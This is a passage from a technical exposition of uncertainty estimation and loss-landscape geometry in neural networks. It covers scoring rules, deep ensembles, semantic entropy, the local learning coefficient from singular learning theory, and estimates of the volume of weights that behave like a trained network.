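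The log score is more sensitive than the Brier score to how confident a mistake is. Giving the right answer a probability of one in a million adds a log penalty of 13.8 nats, twice the penalty for one in a thousand, so a few such mistakes can dominate the log score. The Brier score is almost the same in both cases.

To find the calibration error, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

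Σ_b (n_b/m) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. This is not a proper scoring rule, and a useless model can have a perfect value. Suppose a text contains two kinds of context, equally common. The next word is "yes" in 90% of the first kind and "no" in 90% of the second.

| Model | Calibration error | Loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives each word 50% | 0 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
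| Gives the likelier word 99% | 0.09 | 0.470 | 0.098 |
| Gives the likelier word 90% | 0 | 0.325 | 0.090 |

Calibration error favors a perfectly calibrated model that ignores the context over an overconfident one that is much more useful. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out this weakness and reports proper scores alongside calibration error.

A third kind of test mixes familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones, such as photographs of objects shown to a network that has learned only digits, and measures how well the uncertainty separates them. The usual score, the AUC, depends only on how the inputs rank by uncertainty, so doubling every error bar leaves it unchanged. A high AUC therefore does not mean the error bars are the right size.

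### Deep ensembles

A simple method has done well on all these tests. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the following recipe:

1. Choose a loss that is a proper scoring rule, such as the usual classification loss.
2. Train M networks on all the data, each with different random initial weights and a different order of examples. Five is the recommended number.
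3. Average their predicted probabilities.

They also suggested optionally training on inputs altered slightly to raise the loss. Training each network on its own random resample of the data, a standard technique with other kinds of model, made the results worse. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and for neural networks the extra variety doesn't make up for the missing data.

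An ensemble can show whether a 50% prediction arises because its members disagree or because each member is unsure. Two networks that give "yes" probabilities of 90% and 10% average to 50%, as do two networks that both give 50%. The usual measure of disagreement is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions, where entropy is −Σ p log p. This is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats for the first pair and zero for the second.

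Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested ensembles on ImageNet. The last column of the table gives the values of the formula 0.959 − 0.188 × (1 − 1/M), which fits their losses closely.

| Networks (M) | Error | Loss | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 | 0.865 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 | 0.790 |

When an ensemble's predictions are close together, averaging them lowers the loss by an amount proportional to their variance around their own mean. For M independently drawn networks, this variance is on average 1 − 1/M of the full variance, so five networks give about 80% of the benefit of an unlimited number.

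In another experiment, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. Ensembles with more networks made less certain predictions. Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units of a single network at prediction time and averages several runs, stayed very confident about some letters. The ensemble's members agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1.

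### Does an ensemble approximate the posterior?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one of the candidate models is true and gradually selects it, while an ensemble combines models that may all be wrong.

For example, suppose a coin is fair, but the only two candidate models give heads a probability of 0.4 and 0.6. After 10,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which gives one model a log-likelihood advantage of 100 × ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 40 nats. Bayesian averaging then puts practically all its weight on that model, so it predicts a probability of heads close to either 0.4 or 0.6, depending on luck. An equal average of the two models predicts the correct probability of 0.5.

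Others, including Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, see an ensemble as a rough posterior sample with one point in each of several modes. Sommer and Rügamer accept that ensembles are a strong baseline, but say that they are a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. Training is not guaranteed to reach each mode in proportion to its posterior probability, and one point per mode cannot be used to measure the spread within it.

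In the two-weight model, the loss has a single minimum, so all ensemble members finish at the same point if they train to the end with the same penalty on large weights. Their disagreement for the input (2, 5) is then zero, whereas the posterior standard deviation is 4.9. Ensembles come closer to the posterior in real networks. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble of 50 agreed with HMC more often than a single network did.

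There is good evidence that reaching separate solutions matters, whatever one calls the result. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained small language models that shared the first part of their training and then continued separately, with the remaining data in different orders. They measured disagreement by the spread, which is the average loss of the members minus the loss of the ensemble. Compared with fully independent runs, the fraction of the spread lost was about

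0.857 × (b/T)^0.445,

where b/T is the shared fraction of training. Sharing the first half loses 63% of the spread, and even sharing the first 0.5% loses about 8%.

LoRA ensembles, which train several small adapters on one frozen model, did worse still, with a spread two to four times smaller than that of full copies branched from the same point. This counts against adapter methods, and any method that fits a distribution around one trained network, because they cover only a small part of what independent training would reach.

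### Pixels that are always dark

In the HMC experiments, a faithful posterior did worse on unfamiliar data than ordinary training, even though it captures much that narrow approximations miss. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the sampled networks together scored 44%, while an ordinary trained network scored 69%.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) explained why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. Covariate shift means that the inputs change but the rule linking them to the answers does not. In the standard collection of handwritten digits, some pixels near the border are zero (black) in every image. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, its posterior is the same as its prior. By contrast, ordinary training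 with a penalty on large weights sets the weight to zero.

Suppose there are 100 such pixels, and the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1. The random weights do no harm on normal digits. If a corruption raises all 100 pixels to a brightness of 1, each hidden unit in a sampled network receives an extra random input with standard deviation 0.1 × √100 = 1. These inputs would average out over samples in a linear model, but a ReLU unit sets negative inputs to 0, so a unit that should output 0 outputs 0.4 on average. Later layers then receive a signal that never occurred in training.

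The argument applies to any linear dependence among the inputs, such as two neighbouring pixels that are always equal. For convolutional layers, the relevant dependence is within the small patches that each filter sees.

Izmailov and colleagues tested the explanation by adding noise to digits along chosen directions. The noise hurt the sampled networks but barely affected the ordinary network along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The sampled and ordinary networks were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation. Lowering the posterior temperature to 0.01 made the sampled networks more robust to some corruptions and less robust to others.

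They address this with a prior for the first layer whose covariance is αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs and ε is small. The weights can then vary almost only in directions in which the inputs vary. This made the sampled networks competitive with deep ensembles on most of the shifted data, though they still did worse than an ordinary network on images with altered contrast.

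In the two-weight model with α = 1, this prior would give θ₂ a standard deviation of about 0.02 and cut its contribution to the error bar at (2, 5) from 4.9 to 0.1. The error bar shrinks because the prior assumes that an input that hardly varied in training is irrelevant, not because of any new evidence about θ₂. That assumption is reasonable for border pixels in a blurred photograph but wrong if the new input carries real information.

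### Errors that no member reveals

Ensembles avoid the dark-pixel problem because those weights are close to zero in every member. But this can make them underestimate uncertainty instead. If the true θ₂ is 1, every member of the two-weight ensemble is wrong by about 5 at the input (2, 5), yet their predictions agree perfectly.

Approximations that keep most weights fixed have a similar weakness. When Ovadia and colleagues applied variational inference or dropout only to the last layer, the networks did worse on shifted images than networks with no uncertainty method.

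Some errors don't show up in any distribution over the weights of one network design. In the yes/no example, if no network of a given size can use the context, every ensemble member gives 50%, so their disagreement is zero and doesn't reveal the 0.368 nats of avoidable loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore split a language model's avoidable loss into a visible part, the spread between members, and an invisible part, which remains after averaging.

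They measured both parts across several families of public models and their own character-level models. Both parts shrink as models grow, but the visible part, the spread, shrinks more slowly. In one family trained on web text, a tenfold increase in size lowers the spread by about 31% and the invisible part by about 42%, so a visible share of 20% would rise only to 23%. The shares are uncertain because they depend on an estimate of how unpredictable text is. Most of the ensembles had a higher loss than a single larger model with the same total number of weights or the same training compute, although the gap generally narrowed with size.

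### Comparisons on shifted data

Ovadia and colleagues tested image, text and advertising models on increasingly altered data, including 16 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, and later comparisons followed their approach. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the alterations grew stronger. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test data, but its calibration error rose steeply under strong corruption, and on the advertising data it did more harm than good.

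Ensembles of ten networks were best on most measures, and ensembles of five gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original under medium or heavy corruption, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from its size alone. Variational inference performed best on handwritten digits but was hard to make work on larger problems, so rankings on the easiest dataset poorly predicted rankings on harder ones.

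Recent tests mostly agree. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) repeated part of the protocol with a different residual network on CIFAR-10. Deep ensembles had the best accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar images throughout. Under the heaviest corruption, the accuracy of Monte Carlo dropout fell from 93.6% to 57.8%, and its calibration error rose from 2.1 to 25.1 percentage points.

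Artificial corruptions may not resemble the shifts that occur in practice. Sørensen and colleagues compared nine methods on brain recordings from sleeping rodents. They trained on ordinary mice and tested on mice with narcolepsy, recordings from other laboratories, and rats. The best methods combined several independently trained networks. Averaging improved results modestly on familiar recordings and more on the shifted data. The uncertainty estimates often helped find unfamiliar recordings and faulty signals, but not the passages on which two human scorers disagreed. Disagreement between networks may not reveal ambiguous signals, because more data would not make those signals clear. Some of the shifted datasets contained only four recordings, which limits how precisely the study can rank the methods.

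The advantage of ensembles also depends on the task. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods on ImageNet. A single ordinary network was highly competitive when it could decline to answer where its predictions were most uncertain. Deep ensembles were clearly better at detecting images very different from the training data. Evidential methods, which train one network to output a distribution over class probabilities, were among the weakest on both tests.

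Hofman and colleagues also used uncertainty to choose which examples to label next, a task that should favour epistemic uncertainty because only that kind shrinks with more data. On two collections of tabular data, no method beat labelling the examples where an ordinary network's top two class probabilities were closest, and most did not beat choosing at random. Ensembles did well on CIFAR-10, but mainly because they were better classifiers to begin with.

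### Sampling answers instead of weights

With a language model there is a cheaper way to get varied predictions, which is to ask one model the same question several times. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns the answers into a score:

1. Sample several answers, often about ten.
2. Group those that mean the same, usually with a second model that checks whether each answer implies the other.
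3. Calculate the entropy of the group sizes.

If ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one, the entropy is 0.80 nats. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) estimates the extra computation at five to ten times that of a single answer. This is far less than training several language models would require.

Ten answers are often too few to estimate entropy accurately. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) shows that estimates from typical sample sizes are too low. With 20 equally likely meanings, for instance, the true entropy is 3.0 nats, but an estimate from ten answers cannot exceed 2.3.

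A more basic limitation is that repeated sampling measures how much one model's answers vary, not why. A model asked to name a French city may give ten different correct answers and get a high uncertainty score. It may also give the same false answer ten times and get a score of zero. Comparing separately trained models could in principle expose both cases, because the models would give a similar spread of cities but would disagree about the false answer unless they had all learned the same mistake.

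The best evidence for this advantage concerns single tokens. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the avoidable loss in each context by comparing models with a fixed reference model, usually a much larger one. Among the larger public models, disagreement between separately trained models predicted this loss better than a single model's entropy did. But next-token entropy differs from the variety of meanings in whole answers, and the reference model also makes mistakes.

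Nobody has yet shown that estimating uncertainty over weights is worth the extra computation for whole answers. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) includes as baselines both 16 sampled answers grouped by meaning and five LoRA adapters. But it measures the adapters' disagreement only on the first token, so for free text a difference in results could come from the grouping rather than the weights. Adapters are also a weak substitute for separate models because they retain so little spread. A fair test would draw the same total number of answers from one model and from several independently trained ones, and group them in the same way.

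## Degenerate minima and the local learning coefficient

Zero curvature at a point means only that the loss has no quadratic term there. The loss w⁴, for example, has zero curvature at w = 0 but rises on both sides. The Laplace approximation nevertheless treats a direction with zero curvature as unconstrained by the data. With 50,000 training examples and a prior standard deviation of 1, it gives w a standard deviation of 1, while the exact posterior has one of about 0.04.

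A minimum is degenerate if the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue there. No Gaussian based on the Hessian can be right at every such minimum, because the curvature is zero both in a direction where the loss rises as w⁴ and in one where it never rises. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory instead describes a minimum by how fast the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as the allowed loss falls.

### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

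For a single weight w with loss w², the loss is below ε when |w| is below ε^(1/2), so the acceptable range has length 2ε^(1/2). For loss w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4). Dividing ε by 10,000 makes the range 100 times shorter for w² but only 10 times shorter for w⁴.

With two weights and the loss w₁²w₂², the loss is zero along both axes. The acceptable region is a cross whose arms narrow away from the centre, a shape that no ellipse resembles. Inside a square from −1 to 1, w₂ can vary by √ε/|w₁| either way, or up to the edge of the square if that is closer. Adding up these ranges over all values of w₁ gives an area of

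4√ε × (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

The table compares the cross with an ordinary bowl and with an even more degenerate loss. The square has an area of 4.

| Loss | Area below ε = 10⁻⁴ | Area below ε = 10⁻⁸ | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.0003 | 0.00000003 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | 0.22 | 0.0041 | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 0.76 | 0.080 | 1/4 |

Watanabe found the general law for the volume V(ε) near a minimum as ε goes to zero:

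V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, call the exponent λ the local learning coefficient (LLC). Here λ without a subscript means this exponent, not an eigenvalue. The whole number m is 2 for the cross, which produces its logarithm, and 1 for the other two losses. Once ε is small, each halving of ε requires about λ more bits to specify the weights.

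At an ordinary minimum, where the loss is a quadratic bowl, the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Degenerate directions lower this value. If the loss is a sum of terms in separate weights, their exponents add, so w₁² + w₂⁴ has λ = 1/2 + 1/4, and a third weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing. If the loss is a product of such terms, λ is the smallest exponent, and a tie for smallest adds a logarithmic factor to the volume. Watanabe's theory changes coordinates until the loss near the minimum is such a product, then corrects for how the new coordinates stretch volume. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds λ exactly for any polynomial in two variables, but no comparable algorithm exists for ordinary networks.

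The exponent does not depend on how steep an ordinary direction is, which affects only the constant c. The two-weight model has λ = 1, the same as a bowl with equal curvature in both directions, although θ₂ can move 100 times as far as θ₁. The LLC therefore poorly predicts how much a given amount of noise will harm a network.

Ignoring c does avoid the rescaling problem that affects sharpness scores. For the ReLU network with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², λ is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although λmax differs greatly. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates.

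### Where the posterior concentrates

The posterior probability of a region depends on both its lowest loss and its volume. For a small region around a minimum θ₀, singular learning theory gives

−log(probability) ≈ nL(θ₀) + λ log n + constant,

where the constant is the same for every region, apart from terms that grow more slowly than log n. An ordinary direction adds ½ log n to this sum, and a w⁴ direction adds ¼ log n. The Laplace approximation adds nothing for a w⁴ direction.

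Suppose region A has a loss 0.001 nats lower than region B, but λ is 30 in A and 20 in B. With 50,000 examples, the lower loss favours A by 50 nats, while the smaller λ favours B by 10 × log 50,000 ≈ 108 nats. If the slower-growing terms are similar, nearly all the posterior probability is in B. With a million examples, A's advantage grows to 1,000 nats and B's only to 138, so nearly all the probability is in A. The posterior can thus concentrate on a degenerate solution at first and then move to a more accurate one as data accumulate.

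This result is about Bayesian inference. Lau and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that ordinary training also tends to find solutions with a low λ. They also warn that a low λ need not mean a simple function. In their example, a model with a single weight w between 0 and 1 outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is a simple rule and f₂ is a random lookup table. The lookup table, at w = 0, has λ = 1/16, lower than the λ = 1/2 of the simple rule at w = 1, because the output barely changes as w moves away from 0.

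### From the volume law to an estimator

The average loss of sampled weights also depends on λ, which makes it possible to estimate λ without measuring V(ε). Suppose we sample weights with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(θ)), where β is an inverse temperature. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the density of weights with a rise in loss of e is proportional to e^(λ−1). The sampled rises then have a density proportional to

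e^(λ−1) exp(−nβe),

which is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying the average rise by nβ gives the estimator that Lau and colleagues use:

λ̂ = nβ × (average of L(θ) over the samples − L(θ₀)).

To keep the samples near θ₀, they add a pull of strength γ, so the sampled density is proportional to exp(−nβL(θ) − ½γ|θ − θ₀|²). The calculation has five steps:

1. Calculate the loss L(θ₀) of the trained network.
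2. Set β = 1/log n and choose γ and a step size.
3. Start at θ₀ and run mini-batch Langevin sampling (SGLD), recording the loss of each batch.
4. Discard the early samples, for which Lau and colleagues often use the first 90% of the chain.
5. Average the remaining losses, subtract L(θ₀), and multiply by nβ.

With a million examples, nβ is about 72,400. If the average loss rises from 0.500 to 0.514, the estimate is about 1,000. An error of 0.001 in either loss would shift the estimate by about 72.

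### Settings that change the answer

The pull can erase the difference that the estimator is supposed to detect. For nβ = 72,400 and γ = 1, exact sampling gives the correct values, 0.50 for the loss w² and 0.25 for w⁴. Raising γ to 10,000 changes these to 0.47 and 0.002, because the pull confines w to a range in which w⁴ hardly rises. Lau and colleagues recommend a γ from 1 to 10.

Even so, a chain may stay local in flat directions because it is short rather than because of γ. In the tests on the largest networks, the noise added at each step had a variance of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per weight, and the chain ran for 50,000 steps. A weight that the loss does not constrain would drift by only about 0.03 in that time, whereas γ = 1 would eventually let it spread to a standard deviation of 1.

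Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the loss is still climbing when the chain ends, and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the samples spread too widely, or the calculation overflows and fails. In Cai (2026), *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, doubling the step size raised the estimate for u² from 0.53 to 0.55, when the true value is 0.5. To check the step size, Lau and colleagues calculate how often an acceptance test would accept the steps, and recommend keeping this rate between 90% and 95%.

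*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains the trade-off in choosing nβ. A larger value keeps the samples closer to θ₀ and reduces bias, but makes the estimate noisier. If the value is too small, the chain may move into another basin.

### Finite data and unfinished training

The volume law describes the limit in which ε goes to zero and the amount of data goes to infinity. In this limit, a direction with curvature 10⁻⁸ contributes 1/2 to λ. But at nβ = 72,400 and γ = 1, it contributes only about 0.0004 to the estimate, so the estimator treats it as flat. The estimator would require billions of examples to count the direction fully.

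For degenerate losses, the estimate can approach its limit extremely slowly as nβ grows. The loss u²v² has an exponent of 1/2, but Cai calculates that even perfect sampling with nβ = 10,000 and γ = 0.25 would give 0.43. The error shrinks only as one over a logarithm, so by Cai's formula, reducing it to 0.01 by raising nβ alone would take an nβ of about 10⁴¹.

The theory also assumes that a convergent power series can describe how the outputs vary with the weights, which excludes the kinks in ReLU. It requires a bounded region around the minimum, but the estimator replaces the boundary with a gentle pull toward the minimum, of strength γ. Lau and colleagues conjecture that this does not change the exponent for a suitable γ, and leave the proof to later work.

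A more immediate problem is that training often stops before it reaches a minimum. The sampler can then find weights with lower loss than θ₀, which makes the estimate negative even though a volume exponent cannot be. If the loss were a straight slope with gradient g, the estimate would be

−(nβ)² |g|²/γ.

For nβ = 72,400, γ = 1 and a gradient of length 0.001, this is about −5,200. Curvature limits the effect in a real network, but Cai still obtained an average of −3,161 for small networks that classify digits, after one pass through the training data.

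The estimate also depends on which loss one subtracts. Between the 40th and 100th passes, Cai's estimates rose from 253 to 373 when subtracting the current network's loss, but fell from 117 to 91 when subtracting the lowest loss on the sampled path. Two researchers could therefore use the same samples and reach opposite conclusions about whether the network was becoming more complex.

λ can also be estimated without a reference loss. The gamma distribution has variance λ/(nβ)², so (nβ)² times the variance of the sampled losses gives an estimate. Random differences between batches inflate this variance, and Cai found that they made up 77.5% of it at the 40th pass. With their contribution subtracted, the estimate rose from 180 to 228 by the 100th pass. But a slope still raises this estimate by as much as it lowers the usual one.

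### Why the convergence proofs fail

Even at an exact minimum, it is unclear why the sampler should work. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that existing proofs of SGLD's convergence assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow far from the minimum. Many require a single upper bound on the curvature that holds everywhere.

A quadratic loss meets this requirement, but w⁴ does not. Suppose a chain samples from exp(−w⁴) with step size 0.01. Without noise, each step changes w to w − 0.04w³. A chain at w = 1 moves inwards to 0.96, but one at w = 10 jumps to −30, then to 1,050, and then to about −46 million. Gaussian noise can in principle carry the chain far enough out to diverge like this, whatever the step size.

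Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the same problem arises in deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinearity such as ReLU between them. With N layers, the squared-error loss is a polynomial of degree 2N. The conditions in the proofs therefore hold only for N = 1, the case without degenerate minima.

A short chain with small steps may never reach the region where it would diverge, but that would not explain why it samples the nearby weights in the right proportions. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard this as an open problem.

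### Testing samplers on deep linear networks

Deep linear networks are also useful for testing samplers because mathematicians have worked out their exact exponents. Take two layers with 2-by-2 matrices W₁ and W₂, which should multiply to zero. There are eight weights, so an ordinary minimum would have λ = 4. In these networks, λ is half the smallest number of independent conditions that define the set of perfect solutions near the point:

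- If W₂ = 0 and W₁ is invertible, all four entries of W₂ must stay at zero, so λ = 2.
- If both matrices are zero, there are nearby solutions in which each matrix has rank 1. These need only three conditions, so λ = 3/2.

The Hessian is zero when both matrices are zero, so counting its nonzero eigenvalues would suggest λ = 0. The example also shows why estimates need to be compared with the exact λ at each point. Lau and colleagues had compared theirs, for networks with up to 100 million weights, with the lowest λ among all perfect solutions. Here that lowest value would be 3/2, even at points where the correct value is 2.

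Hitchcock and Hoogland calculated the exact λ at two kinds of point. "Special" points are the most degenerate, with the lowest λ, and are available for networks of about 100,000 to 100 million weights. "Generic" points are usually less degenerate, but their exact λ is so laborious to find that the test networks had only about 10,000 weights. Each chain ran for 50,000 steps on a million examples, with γ = 1.

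They compared five samplers: plain SGLD, two versions of it that adapt the step size for each weight to its recent gradients (RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD), and two that use momentum (SGHMC and SGNHT).

Every sampler had an average relative error near zero at some step size, but individual estimates varied, and the right step size was hard to find. With plain SGLD, a substantial fraction of chains diverged at the step sizes that gave the most accurate averages. The two adaptive versions stayed accurate over a wider range of step sizes and their errors varied less, although their advantage was smaller at 100 million weights than at 10 million. They also ranked networks by λ more accurately, and in many applications the ranking matters more than the exact values.

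When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD gave estimates orders of magnitude above d/2, the largest possible value of λ. Hitchcock and Hoogland count this as an advantage because the failure is obvious even when the true λ is unknown. AdamSGLD's estimates worsened gradually, with no clear sign of failure.

The errors also depended on the kind of minimum. In the small networks, plain SGLD was accurate at generic points but underestimated λ at special ones. The adaptive samplers overestimated λ at generic points, which Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain. The momentum methods did best overall. A comparison between two networks can therefore be biased if one is more degenerate than the other.

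Success on this benchmark may not carry over to other networks. The rule that λ is half the number of conditions is exact for deep linear networks, but in general it is an upper bound. For example, the loss w⁴ has one condition, w = 0, so the rule gives 1/2, but the true λ is 1/4. The benchmark leaves out some of the degeneracy that the LLC is meant to capture.

### Tracking language models during training

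Researchers mostly use the LLC to follow a network through training, where changes in the estimate can be informative even if its absolute value is unreliable. Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower estimates and better test accuracy in an image classifier. Hitchcock and Hoogland tracked single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in a small language model. Their curves were consistent across step sizes with RMSPropSGLD but not with plain SGLD, though they had no exact value to check the curves against.

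The most detailed test at a larger scale is by Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied how Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, predicts the closing bracket in nested sequences at all 154 of its published training checkpoints. They divided the model into 144 components, measured how much removing each one changed the model's predictions, and compared these effects with the geometry of each component's weights.

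They measured loss as the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum, even during training. But λ then describes how tightly the model's current behaviour, including its mistakes, constrains the weights, rather than how tightly the data constrains them.

Ji and colleagues found that standard SGLD settings moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the predictions. A pull strong enough to prevent this left samples that reflected only the pull. They therefore drew Gaussian perturbations and kept those that preserved the model's predictions. Within this region the loss was almost exactly quadratic, and the estimate was close to

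½ Σᵢ nβμᵢ/(nβμᵢ + γ),

where μᵢ are the eigenvalues of the component's Fisher matrix. Each direction with curvature well above γ/(nβ) adds 1/2, and each one well below it adds almost nothing. At nβ/γ = 10,000, the next correction to this formula was typically only 0.03%. In this model, then, the local estimate contained almost no information beyond the curvature.

The eigenvalues also had no gap between steep and flat directions, so the count never leveled off. It grew roughly as the 0.6 power of nβ/γ for ratios between 10,000 and a million. Raising the ratio tenfold makes the estimate about four times as large, so an LLC for such a model means little without the settings used to estimate it.

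The estimates still had some connection with what the components did. At the final checkpoint, their rank correlation with the effects of removing components was 0.64, though it fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Changes in the count between checkpoints also followed changes in those effects across the whole model. But the correlation was only 0.09 for the 26 components that earlier tests had identified as doing the bracket task, because these components became more influential mainly by strengthening directions that the count already included.

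## Estimating the volume of weights that behave alike

The LLC measures how fast the volume of low-loss weights shrinks, but not how large that volume is. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume itself, expressed as the probability that a network would behave like the trained one if someone drew its weights at random, as developers do before training.

### The region and its probability

A weight vector θ is in the region if the KL divergence from the trained network stays below a cutoff ε, usually 0.01 nats, all along the straight line from the trained weights θ₀ to θ. The region's local volume is the probability that weights drawn from the initialization distribution, typically a Gaussian, land inside it. The negative base-2 logarithm of this probability is roughly the number of bits needed to specify a network that behaves this way.

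Scherlis and Belrose use a Gaussian because the ordinary volume is often infinite, for example when some weights are connected to pixels that are always dark. Under a Gaussian, such a weight multiplies the probability by 1. They prefer the KL divergence over the loss because the divergence needs no labels and is always zero at θ₀, even if training stopped before reaching a minimum.

The straight-line condition leaves out many equivalent networks. The ReLU network w₂·max(0, w₁x) computes the same function at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), but halfway between them, at (5.5, 0.55), its output for x = 1 is about 3 instead of 1, so the region around (1, 1) excludes (10, 0.1). The condition also generally excludes copies of a network with hidden units swapped. The local volume is the size of only one neighbourhood, and the total volume of weights that compute the function can be much larger.

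### Why random directions give too small a volume

The basic estimator comes from Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, who used a cutoff on the loss instead of the KL divergence:

1. Draw a random direction u.
2. Find the distance r(u) to the edge of the region by binary search, which repeatedly halves the interval that contains the edge.
3. Raise r(u) to the power d, the number of weights, and average over many directions.
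4. Multiply by the volume of a ball of radius 1.

A narrow cone of length r has a volume proportional to r^d. Such cones fill the whole region, so averaging r^d over all directions gives the region's volume exactly, up to a constant factor. The Gaussian version replaces r^d with an integral of the Gaussian density along the line.

The estimator is therefore unbiased, yet in practice it is almost always far too low. Take an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 0.1 along the other half. Its volume is 0.1⁵⁰⁰ = 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ times that of the unit ball. A random direction has about half of its squared length along the short axes, so

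1/r² ≈ ½ × 1 + ½ × 100 = 50.5.

This gives r ≈ 0.141 and r¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁸⁵², which is 352 orders of magnitude too small. The error is the same gap between harmonic and geometric means as in the million-weight example.

Most of the exact average comes from directions that have only about 1% of their squared length along the short axes. Fewer than one in 10³⁵⁰ random directions is like that, so averaging over a thousand random directions would typically raise the estimate only to about 10⁻⁸²⁰.

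The typical radius of 0.141 is still a useful measure of robustness, because random noise also moves the weights in typical directions. The volume depends mostly on directions with a long radius, and noise practically never moves the weights in those directions.

### Sampling flat directions more often

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling more often from directions in which the region is likely to extend far. They multiply each random direction u by a matrix P with determinant 1 to get v = Pu, and find the distance r to the region's edge along v. They average (r/|v|)^d instead of r^d. Dividing by |v|^d corrects for the uneven sampling, so the estimator remains unbiased.

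In the ellipsoid example, the ideal P multiplies the components of u along the long axes by √10 and those along the short axes by 1/√10. Every direction then gives exactly 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, so one sample is enough.

For a real network, we have to guess which directions are long. The Adam optimizer already stores a running average s of each weight's squared gradient. The loss tends to have low curvature along weights with small gradients, so P can stretch each weight's component roughly in proportion to 1/(√s + c), where the small constant c prevents extreme values.

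A larger estimate is usually a better one. An unbiased estimate of a positive quantity has at most a 1/k probability of being more than k times the true value, because otherwise its average would be too high. The probability of an overestimate by 100 orders of magnitude is therefore at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and an error of that size hardly matters when the samples differ by thousands or millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose can thus treat each estimate as a lower bound and choose c to make it as large as possible.

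### Results for three networks

| Network | Weights | Data for the KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier of handwritten digits | 4,810 | 773 images |
| ConvNeXt image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 3.4 million | 1,024 images |
| Pythia 31M, a language model | 31 million | 10,926 tokens |

For Pythia 31M, the estimated probability is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. That is nearly 12 orders of magnitude, or 39 bits, per weight, although a file can store each weight in 16 bits.

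The strict cutoff explains little of this, because raising it tenfold adds only about 15 million orders of magnitude. Some of the remainder may come from the estimator underestimating the volume, and some from trained weights that are very unlikely under the initialization distribution. For example, a Gaussian's density six standard deviations from zero is lower than at its peak by a factor of about 2^26, or 26 bits.

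The estimated volume fell throughout Pythia's training, quickly at first and then smoothly, as expected if specifying the model takes more bits as it learns. Stretching the random directions with Adam's averages raised the estimates by several times their spread, so sampling more directions without this correction would hardly have helped.

### Poisoned networks

Huang and colleagues devised a way to make networks that fit their training data but generalize badly. They trained on

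(1 − β) × average of −log p + β × average of −log(1 − p),

where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. The first average covers the training examples and the second covers a separate "poison" set, on which the network learns to be wrong. With photographs of house numbers, an ordinary network and a poisoned one both classified all the training images correctly, but they scored 97.1% and 28.2% on test images.

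The regions around good minima were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger in volume than those around bad ones. With 270,000 weights, radii only 9% longer in every direction would produce a ratio that large.

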